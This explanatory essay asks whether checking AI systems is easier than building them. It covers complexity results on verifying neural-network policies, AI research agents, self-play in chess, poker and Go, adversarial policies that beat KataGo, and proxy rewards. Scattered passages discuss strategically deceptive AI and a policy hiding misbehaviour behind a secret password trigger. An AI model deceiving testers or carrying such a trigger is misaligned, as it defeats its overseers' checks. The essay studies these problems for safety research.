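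When challenged, Wentworth defended a narrower position. He thinks people cannot safely delegate an AI system's alignment if their survival depends on a property of the system that nobody can check, though he does not claim that all important properties are hard to check. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI. A commenter replied that people can check for some forms of deception. Finding them would be evidence about the training process, the commenter argued, and developers could stop using that process until they understood it better.

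According to one comment, the disagreement goes back to a 2022 exchange between Wentworth and Christiano about AI systems that do alignment research. Wentworth had argued that the great majority of proposals that look good to a reviewer are not good, even if the reviewer is fairly skilled. Christiano thought it was obviously wrong that checking is no easier than producing until the checker is "basically perfect". Wentworth agreed that this was a crux.

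The value of a better reviewer depends on what share of the convincing proposals are good. Suppose a million possible proposals would convince a reviewer but only 1,000 of them are good, and an AI system picks one of the million at random. That proposal has a 0.1% chance of being good. A better reviewer who rejects 90% of the bad proposals and none of the good ones raises the chance to about 1%, which is a tenfold improvement but still nearly useless. If half of the convincing proposals that a system submits are good, the same improvement in the reviewer raises the chance from 50% to about 91%.

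How much an imperfect checker helps therefore depends on how the producer chooses its proposals. Christiano objected that Wentworth's counting argument applies equally to human researchers, who also write for reviewers. Wentworth replied that human authors can examine their own reasoning and don't have to rely only on how the result looks. The counting argument is most worrying for a system trained purely to win the reviewer's approval, because that training rewards convincing mistakes as much as good work.

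### Research papers written by AI agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a certain kind of model for tables. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model usage, credits for running experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

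Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but their research judgement was much weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

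The agents could also use a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults the human experts found. On the second paper, for instance, it objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's criticism. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the AI reviewer again rejected the drafts and the agent again failed to produce an acceptable paper.

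This suggests that AI systems can recognise bad research more easily than they can produce good research. But both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues note, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. To measure the AI reviewer's accuracy, researchers would have to give it good papers as well. The reviewer was also too lenient, usually returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

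The human grades are more trustworthy, although the graders had their own preferred approaches to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months working on the same questions, so the experiment shows that experts can judge work they could do themselves, whereas supervisors of more capable systems would need to judge work beyond their own abilities.

Ordinary peer review is less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewing a paper may well be easier than writing one, as Christiano says, but a reliable review is much harder to produce than an ordinary one.

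Other studies comparing how well models produce and check answers give mixed results. Song and colleagues contrast Sudoku with factual recall, and their results suggest that the gap depends on the task. Kirgis and colleagues report from separate benchmark tests that frontier models have become more accurate at tasks but remain poor at telling whether they have succeeded. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar problem in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. These tests use different tasks and measures, so they do not give a single figure for how much easier checking is.

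How easily research can be checked also depends on what the producer hands over. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code. Only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any check that their results were new. A reviewer without this information is like the semiprime buyer who does not have the factors. The percentages are approximate because the sample is small and the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

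### Proofs with and without a proof checker

Mathematics is one of the strongest cases for Christiano's side of the argument, but even there the work of checking depends on the form of the proof. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that asks for complete arguments in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. At least two of the problems had been open for years before the experts who set them found solutions, so few people were qualified to check the model's attempts.

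In August OpenAI released solutions to ten other problems, along with versions of the proofs in Lean, a language whose proof checker can confirm every step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes results that resolve two problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quartz (2026), all ten problems had been open for at least ten years, and the manuscript is 249 pages long. Lean programmers mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and OpenAI's files do not contain the word.

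The proof checker can verify the proofs in the Lean files, so a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal definitions and theorems express the original problems, rather than follow 249 pages of argument. The producer does the extra work of writing every step in a form that the checker accepts.

Proof checking works only for claims that someone can state formally. The reviewers rejected the two machine-learning papers for faults such as hand-picked data, poorly justified experiments and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. A proof checker could confirm every calculation in those papers without finding any of these faults.

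## Checking a system on every input

A school that buys timetabling software can check each timetable as it comes out. Before paying, it may also want to know that the program will never produce a clash, whatever teachers, classes and rooms someone enters, which is a claim about the program's whole policy.

Let f be the policy and let J(x, y) be a judge, a fast program that decides whether output y is acceptable for input x. Checking one output takes one run of f and one of J. Checking the policy means establishing that J accepts f(x) for every x, and there are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits. A single bad input refutes the claim, and anyone can confirm it quickly by running f and J, so the claim belongs to coNP. If no bad input exists, there is no obvious short proof of that.

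### A formula turned into a policy

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, uses a short reduction to show that checking a policy can be as hard as any problem in coNP:

1. Take any Boolean formula with m variables.
2. Build a policy that reads m bits, treats them as a setting of the variables and evaluates the formula.
3. Have the policy take a harmless action if the formula comes out true and a harmful one if it comes out false.
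4. The policy is then harmless on every input exactly when the formula is true for every setting.

The formula "x or not x" gives a policy that is always harmless, while "x or y" gives one that does harm when x and y are both 0. Building the policy from a formula takes very little time, so a fast check for harmlessness would also be a fast way to recognise formulas that are always true, and P would equal NP.

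In a single-author preprint, Yao draws much larger conclusions, claiming that checking whether an AI's error rate is below one in a million is coNP-complete. But a formula that fails for only one setting of its m input bits gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof covers only tolerances below that. For a policy with 100 input bits, this limit is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and it falls as m grows. If the true error rate were one in a million or more, three million random tests would find no errors at most about 5% of the time.

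Yao replies that a capable AI with the wrong goal would seek out the rare cases where things go wrong, so average error rates are falsely reassuring. This is a good reason to care about the worst case, but it does not extend the theorem to larger tolerances. The paper's claim that safe policies are a vanishingly small fraction of all policies is weaker still, because the counting argument relies on only one function being safe. In an experiment meant to show how rare safe policies are, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies, or about 186, met a looser safety threshold.

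### Neural networks

The reduction also works for neural networks. Many networks use ReLU units, which add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) gives "x and y", and 1 − x gives "not x". A modest number of these units can evaluate any formula, so checking whether the network ever outputs 0 is as hard as checking whether the formula is ever false.

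Guy Katz and colleagues proved a more general result in 2017. For ReLU networks and simple linear requirements, deciding whether any input in a bounded range breaks the requirement is NP-complete. Confirming that no input breaks it is the corresponding coNP problem. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) builds on this result.

Exact verifiers exist, but they can take exponential time. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function that is easy to check. But a deep network with many inputs can have an enormous number of regions.

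Faster tools compute bounds instead. Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. These ranges are often too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, the method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The method may therefore reject a system that meets the requirement, though any system it accepts does meet it.

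Agarwal tried this method on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The bounds certified the requirement on boxes covering up to 49% of that region and were inconclusive on boxes covering 64% or more. An exact verifier could determine almost instantly whether the network meets the requirement, because 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions and the lowest output in each is at a corner. The experiment therefore shows only that interval bounds can fail on a network that is easy to verify, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation that complete verification is impossible.

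For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, even a bad input may not be a usable certificate. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version in which each position attends to exactly one other. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem. If accepting an input stands for misbehaving on it, this is the problem of deciding whether the transformer is safe on every input.

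This is because a small transformer can count to extremely large numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers of modest size whose shortest accepted input is doubly exponential in length, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴺ. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits, so nobody could write such an input down. However, the result requires inputs of unlimited length. If a model reads only a window of moderate length, any bad input is short enough to write down and test, and the problem is back in coNP.

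### Programs that run their own verifier

For arbitrary programs, the check is impossible even with unlimited time. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) consider a verifier that takes any program and any judge and determines whether the judge would accept all the program's outputs. As in the halting example, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text and then makes the verdict wrong, by giving a bad output if the verdict is "aligned" and a good one if it is "misaligned".

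This paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), also peer-reviewed, had already presented a similar result about whether a program would harm people. Both results follow from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, if some programs compute a function with a certain property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs by that property. An earlier preprint of the 2025 paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that it "rephrases established theorems in the light of AI".

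The proof applies only to a verifier that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A verifier that may also answer "unknown" can do so for the program built to contradict it and could still be useful for the programs people want to run. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. Melo and colleagues respond that a computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ states, so checking it exhaustively would take a much larger computer. This is true, but it makes the check impractical rather than impossible. Agarwal notes that the undecidability result does not cover deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

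### Three things a verifier cannot combine

Agarwal, an independent researcher, argues in a single-author preprint that a verifier can have any two of the following three properties but not all three.

| Method | Never passes a bad system | Never fails a good system | Runs in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifiers for networks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interval bounds and similar methods | Yes | No | Yes |
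| Approving every system | No | Yes | Yes |

The argument combines two theorems. One restates the hardness results for networks and programs, so for ReLU networks it depends on P ≠ NP. The other is that a polynomial-time verifier can test a system on only a limited number of inputs, and a good and a bad system may behave identically on all of them. For example, a policy that misbehaves only when it receives one secret 20-letter password will almost certainly pass a billion random tests, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords.

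The testing theorem assumes that two such systems always exist, and its proof counts only the tests, even though Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. In the paper's running example, a system outputs 1 for every number above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal says no verifier can tell θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without testing a number between them. But a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, and one that cannot could test 0.05 itself, for which the two systems give different outputs.

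The theorem therefore limits testers who cannot see inside the system and do not know which inputs to try. If P equalled NP, a verifier could read the weights of a ReLU network and decide in polynomial time whether it meets a linear requirement on every input in a bounded range. Agarwal's claim that the limit would remain even if P equalled NP is therefore wrong for these networks.

### A system checking its own reading of a rule

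In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) studies a system that must interpret its own instructions. Suppose it must be helpful, honest and protective of privacy, and each requirement has two possible meanings. "Helpful" can mean doing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations.

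Young adds two constraints. A system that does what users request must record conversations, and a system that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both.

If each of n ambiguous words has two meanings, there are 2ⁿ combinations of meanings. Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies every constraint is NP-complete, by translating satisfiability into this problem. Each variable becomes a word, the values true and false become the word's two meanings, and each part of the formula becomes a constraint.

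The proof concerns finding a consistent reading. Checking one is easy, because a system that has already chosen its meanings can go through the constraints one at a time. The proof does not address whether a consistent reading is the one the author of the rules intended, or whether the system acts on it.

Young, the paper's author, nevertheless concludes that a system which answers quickly when the rules are complex cannot have verified its reading completely. Worst-case hardness does not imply this about any particular set of rules. Twenty ambiguous words with two meanings each give about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in about a second. Young also suggests that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) may be a symptom of the same difficulty, but the proof provides no evidence for this.

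### Finding a flaw and designing a system without one

Designing a sound system may be even harder than checking one. Commenting on Christiano's description of Opt, an imaginary optimiser, Wei Dai suggested the following ranking and compared it with how cryptographers work.

| Task | Level | Counterpart in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a reported flaw is real | P | – |
| Find a flaw in a design | NP | Individual researchers break a cipher |
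| Establish that a design has no flaw | coNP | Experts trust a cipher after many attacks fail |
| Produce a design with no flaw | Σ₂P | The whole field takes part in government-sponsored contests |
| Show that no sound design exists | Π₂P | Nobody knows how to do it |

Producing a sound design means finding one that behaves well on every input, which has the form of a Σ₂P question. Π₂P questions reverse the order of the quantifiers. Proving that no sound design exists has this form, because it requires showing that for every design there is an input on which it fails.

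Dai offered the ranking as a question, and it assumes that people can quickly recognise a flaw. Christiano doubted that the levels matter much in practice. He said that both NP and Σ₂P contain problems nobody can solve, so progress on either depends on some special structure. Dai replied that the level also affects how people can convince others that they have solved a problem.

Buck observed that Opt can find a given policy's bad inputs but cannot search directly for a policy that has none. A designer could alternate between finding a policy that handles all the known bad inputs and looking for a new bad input, but this might take an exponential number of rounds. As a fallback, Buck suggested searching the finished policy for bad inputs and not running it if there are any, so that the worst outcome is a system that does nothing.

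Another commenter, Ofer, worried that a deceptive policy might behave well during testing. Christiano answered that if the policy misbehaved on any input, the search would find that input. The search requires a program to recognise bad behaviour on a given input. Ofer doubted that anyone could write one, and Christiano hoped to get most of it from Opt.

### Restricting what has to be checked

Dai's list also includes the more manageable task of finding a design along with a clear argument that it is sound. The design and the argument together form a certificate, so this task is in NP. Programmers do something similar when they prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order. The proof covers infinitely many inputs because the program has a simple structure.

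Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, surveys many of these hardness results and notes that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann still argues that building an aligned system for open-ended use is generally infeasible. The hardness results alone do not establish this, because a designer can choose a system that is easy to check.

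Restricting the input range can make exhaustive testing possible. A controller with 30 input bits has about a billion possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. A message of 40 eight-bit characters has 320 bits and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible values, which is too many to test.

Designers can also restrict the outputs. Melo and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that should report a probability but sometimes produces numbers below 0 or above 1. A final step that replaces these with 0 or 1, respectively, guarantees a valid number for every image without anyone having to examine the rest of the network.

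They generalise this into a filter. The judge examines each output before it leaves the system, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. If the model always stops, the combined system satisfies the judge on every input. The filter replaces a check on all inputs with a check on one output at a time, so it needs a judge that is correct and fast. A timetable program could use such a filter, with "no timetable found" as the default, but nobody has a correct and fast judge for minimax moves in chess. Großmann also cites work by Ball and colleagues that identifies settings where filtering a language model's outputs is computationally intractable.

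Agents are also difficult to check because they call a model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues warn in their preprint that this loop may never end, and that a judge defined for single outputs guarantees nothing about the whole sequence. They propose forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number, but an agent taking a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach it.

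In another single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that restricting a system to finite, halting designs makes only one fixed system checkable. If the system can rewrite itself, its next version may be unsafe, and no algorithm can predict this for every possible system. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting safety certificate. But a designer does not need an algorithm that works for every system. If the filter lies outside the part that the system can rewrite, and each new version still stops within a time limit, the guarantee about single outputs still holds after every change. Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions a loss of generality, which a designer may be willing to accept.

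Finally, a developer can accept a weaker guarantee, such as a low error rate on a stated range of inputs. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim specify what it covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI's 2023 claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content was based on an internal set of test prompts and does not bound the rate on other prompts.

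## Learning strong play from the results of games

In most chess positions, nobody can check whether a move is the minimax move, so a training program cannot reward a player for choosing it. The program can reward the player for winning, because the rules determine the result of any finished game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used this reward to train AlphaZero, which started from random play knowing only the rules. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

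### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs. The first is a list of probabilities p, one for each move. The second is a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player about to move. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network proposes moves for the current position by giving them probabilities.
2. A tree search tries the moves out. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability, a high estimated value and few visits so far. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates v there, and the search averages this into its estimates for the moves that led to it. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second list of probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move.
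3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. For the positions in the game, a training algorithm adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

The adjusted network then plays the next games. The adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

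Here θ is the network's weights, c is a constant, and πᵀ log p is the sum of π × log p over all moves. Suppose the network gives v = 0.4 and the player loses. The first term is then (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. Suppose the search divided its simulations between three moves in the shares 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the network had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second term, with its minus sign, is about 0.87, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the shares exactly. The third term only discourages large weights.

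Of these quantities, only z comes from an exact check. The search that produces π relies on the network's estimates, so the second term rewards agreement with a longer calculation by the same program. This calculation is usually better because it looks ahead and combines many estimates, but it can be wrong.

The result z is exact for the game that the program played, but it can differ from the minimax value. Suppose a position is lost against perfect replies, but the program wins from it 60% of the time because its opponent, a copy of itself, often misses the right reply. The average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the first term of the loss is lowest on average when v is 0.2, although the minimax value is −1.

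Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how often a player wins from a losing position in Connect Four, a game for which an exact solver exists. They trained AlphaZero-style programs and examined 60 of their self-play games. In 814 positions, the player about to move was losing, according to the solver. That player still won the game in 117 of them (14%), so the training signal for those positions was a win.

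### Beating a copy of oneself

If a network already played perfectly, an idealised version of this loop would leave it unchanged. Suppose v equals the minimax value of every position and p gives positive probability only to minimax moves. Every self-play game then ends with the result that v predicted, so the first term is zero. The search averages correct values and finds no better moves than the network's, so π need not differ from p. The real program adds noise to its choices to explore, so its games would still contain some mistakes.

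But a player can stop improving long before it plays perfectly. Suppose a Go network rates a certain shape of group as safe when it is not. The opponent uses the same network, so it seldom attacks such groups. The games end as both sides predicted, so training does not correct the error.

Beating an earlier version is also weak evidence that a program has become stronger overall. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, replaced its best player with a newer version only if the newer one won 55% of their games. AlphaZero has no such test and always uses its latest network. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows paper would pass AlphaGo Zero's test against one who always shows rock, winning every round. A player who always shows scissors would then replace paper, and one who always shows rock would replace scissors, so after three replacements the best player would be the same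 as at the start.

### The best possible opponent

Exploitability is a better measure of how far a player is from perfect play. It is how far the player's average result falls below the game's value when facing the opponent that does best against them. The game tree with four leaves has a value of 3. A first player who goes Left can be held to 2, so their exploitability is 1, while one who goes Right has an exploitability of 0.

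Computing it exactly requires finding the best opponent, which traditionally means searching the whole game tree. With the player's own moves fixed, a chess tree would still have about 10⁶⁰ final positions.

Researchers have completed the calculation for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, one form of poker that people play competitively. It has two players, and the rules fix the size and number of bets. Because the players cannot see each other's cards, the counterpart of minimax play is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain on average by switching to another. These strategies give a probability for each action, since a player who always bluffed with the same cards would be predictable.

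Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015) that they had essentially solved this game. Their extended version, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), describes how their program, Cepheus, also learned from self-play. At each decision, Cepheus keeps a running total of regret for each action, which measures how much better that action would have done than the program's actual choices. If the totals are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and 0 for folding, the program calls three quarters of the time and raises one quarter. Totals never fall below zero, so the program can return to an action that has done badly as soon as that action proves useful.

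Unlike AlphaZero, Cepheus updated its strategy for every part of the game in each round. It ran for 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. Bowling and colleagues then computed the strategy's exploitability with a 2011 method that uses the structure of poker. They found that the best possible opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game.

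Bowling and colleagues call this essentially solved because a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably distinguish it from zero. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even after 61 million hands, an average gain of up to about one thousandth of a big blind per hand could not be reliably distinguished from luck.

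They also compared how older poker programs did against Cepheus and against each program's best possible opponent. The losses are in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0 | 0.986 |

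The 2009 program did slightly better than its predecessor against Cepheus but was far more exploitable. The match results have margins of error of about 2.5, so small differences between them mean little. The results also would not have shown how badly each program could lose, because Cepheus plays an almost unbeatable strategy and does not adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

### Positions with known answers

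For most of chess and Go, researchers can only test samples of a program's moves, in positions where exact answers exist. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, with endgame tables. They covered all non-trivial endings with three or four pieces, kings included, and kept the positions in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a mistake whenever Leela failed to keep a win or turned a draw into a loss, but a slow win was as good as a fast one. Adding up their counts for nine endings gives these totals for about 20.7 million positions:

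| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With a strong network and a small search, Leela made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, though nobody had rewarded it for agreeing with the tables. It did worse in some unusual positions. Only 3.4% of queen-against-rook positions are draws, and without search the strong network made mistakes in 2% of these draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. The network may have learned less about positions that were rare in its training games, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often they appeared there.

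Search sometimes led to a worse move. In one position, the network ranked a winning pawn move first, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. The search settled on the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations. Stopping the search earlier in a training game would have trained the network towards the king move.

The gap is larger in harder positions. Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the study to five-piece endings. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some of the difficult five-piece endings were far beyond Leela's strongest network, even with deep search. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela missed after examining 60 million positions. The network's probabilities had helped steer 92.5% of the search towards a different first move.

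Husna and Müller tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learned mainly by self-play. They used endgame puzzles that split into separate small battles, so an exact solver can find the best moves. On 22 problems from a book, KataGo with a strong network and a small search found a winning move in 74% of attempts. In matches that started from easier positions derived from such problems, it kept its win against the solver 90.8% of the time. The success rate rose at first and then fell as they increased the search from 100 to 102,400 visits (search steps) per move. The book problems are unusually delicate, with a margin of half a point, so KataGo probably makes fewer decisive mistakes in the endings of ordinary games.

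Where a solver exists, a developer can also reward perfect moves directly. Kong and colleagues tried this in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid and whoever is left with the poisoned corner square loses. Their programs trained in the usual way played no perfect games out of 60 in Connect Four or on either of two Chomp boards. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of the mistakes there may have been harmless.

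Kong and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded the solver's moves. On the larger Chomp board (10 by 11 squares), the program played all 60 of its games perfectly, but in positions reached by random moves it agreed with the solver in only 29 of 35 cases. In Connect Four it improved but still played no perfect game. These were small experiments on two games, and Kong and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

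Perfect play can be hard to learn even when it is easy to check. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) argue that AlphaZero-style programs struggle with games such as Nim because the results of games give the programs little help in finding the pattern behind the right moves.

### An amateur strategy that beat KataGo

Even a program that rarely makes mistakes may be highly exploitable, because an opponent can steer the game towards the positions where it makes them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to do this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of themselves and learned only from their own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

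The first adversary beat a version of KataGo that used no search by getting it to pass too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules in use. After Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule about passing, a second adversary exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

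This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. But the adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time.

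KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, which forms a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Other researchers argued in 2020 that such cycles become less common among strong players in games like Go. KataGo's defeats show that strong players can still be part of one.

Training an adversary against a player can show that the player is exploitable, but it can't show that the player isn't. If the adversary wins reliably, its win rate gives a lower bound on how exploitable the player is. If it fails, a better adversary might still succeed.

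### Defending against the next attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had already begun to start a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The share was 0.08% in December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a percent.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
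- They also trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns. This tested the idea that such a network has trouble recognising large rings.

| Defence | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% for the original adversary | 56% against the May 2024 network, at 65,536 visits |
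| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer | 2.5% for the original adversary, at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence worked well against existing attacks, but new adversaries found other versions of the ring attack. People see little difference between these versions and can defend against one about as easily as another. One new adversary also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

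The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play probably causes the weakness, since the transformer had it too, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. Their results cover KataGo's networks up to May 2024 and do not show whether later versions share the weakness.

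### The goal that the reward describes

Let u(a, b) be the average result of player a against opponent b. A minimax player maximizes the lowest value of u(a, b) over all possible opponents b. Self-play raises u(a, b) only for the opponents that appear in training, most of which are recent versions of a. Anyone can estimate a's average result against those opponents by playing the games, but in chess and Go nobody can compute the lowest value of u(a, b) over all possible opponents.

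Winning against training opponents is a good substitute for perfect play when those opponents find and exploit the player's mistakes. Cepheus came very close to perfect play because its training covered every situation in its game. KataGo's training covered only a tiny part of Go, and playing mostly against copies of itself probably gave it little practice in defending large rings.

Training against more opponents narrows the gap but takes a lot of computation. Any fixed attack takes little computation to defend against, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. They suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computation, or training a population of different players, as some developers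 have done in other games.

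## Rewards for tasks whose success cannot be computed

A chess program can learn from the results of its games, but most of the work people want from a language model has no such clear result. A training run might score a million attempts, and an expert who needed ten minutes to judge each one would take about 83 working years. The expert would also be unable to verify some objectives, such as writing code without security holes.

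When success cannot be computed, developers train on a proxy reward, a score that a computer can produce for every attempt. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises that score, so what the system learns depends heavily on what the proxy measures.

### From proof checkers to rubrics

Developers call a reward verifiable if a program computes it, such as by running a proof checker or a set of tests. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) notes that the gap between proxy and goal can disappear when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, because the proof checker accepts exactly what the user wants, a valid proof.

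Other verifiable rewards rely on weaker checks. A program can compare the final answer to a maths question with a stored answer, but this ignores the reasoning. A model that guesses among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and training then strengthens whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Unit tests compare a program's output on sample inputs with the expected output, so a sorting program that had memorised the right output for five test inputs would pass all five tests.

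A reward can differ from the goal even when a program computes it without error. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book about training with verifiable rewards, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

When no program can score the task, developers often use a learned model of human preference. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number r, and adjust it to fit the formula

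P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. A score of 8 therefore means that people would probably prefer the answer to one that scores 6, not that the answer is good.

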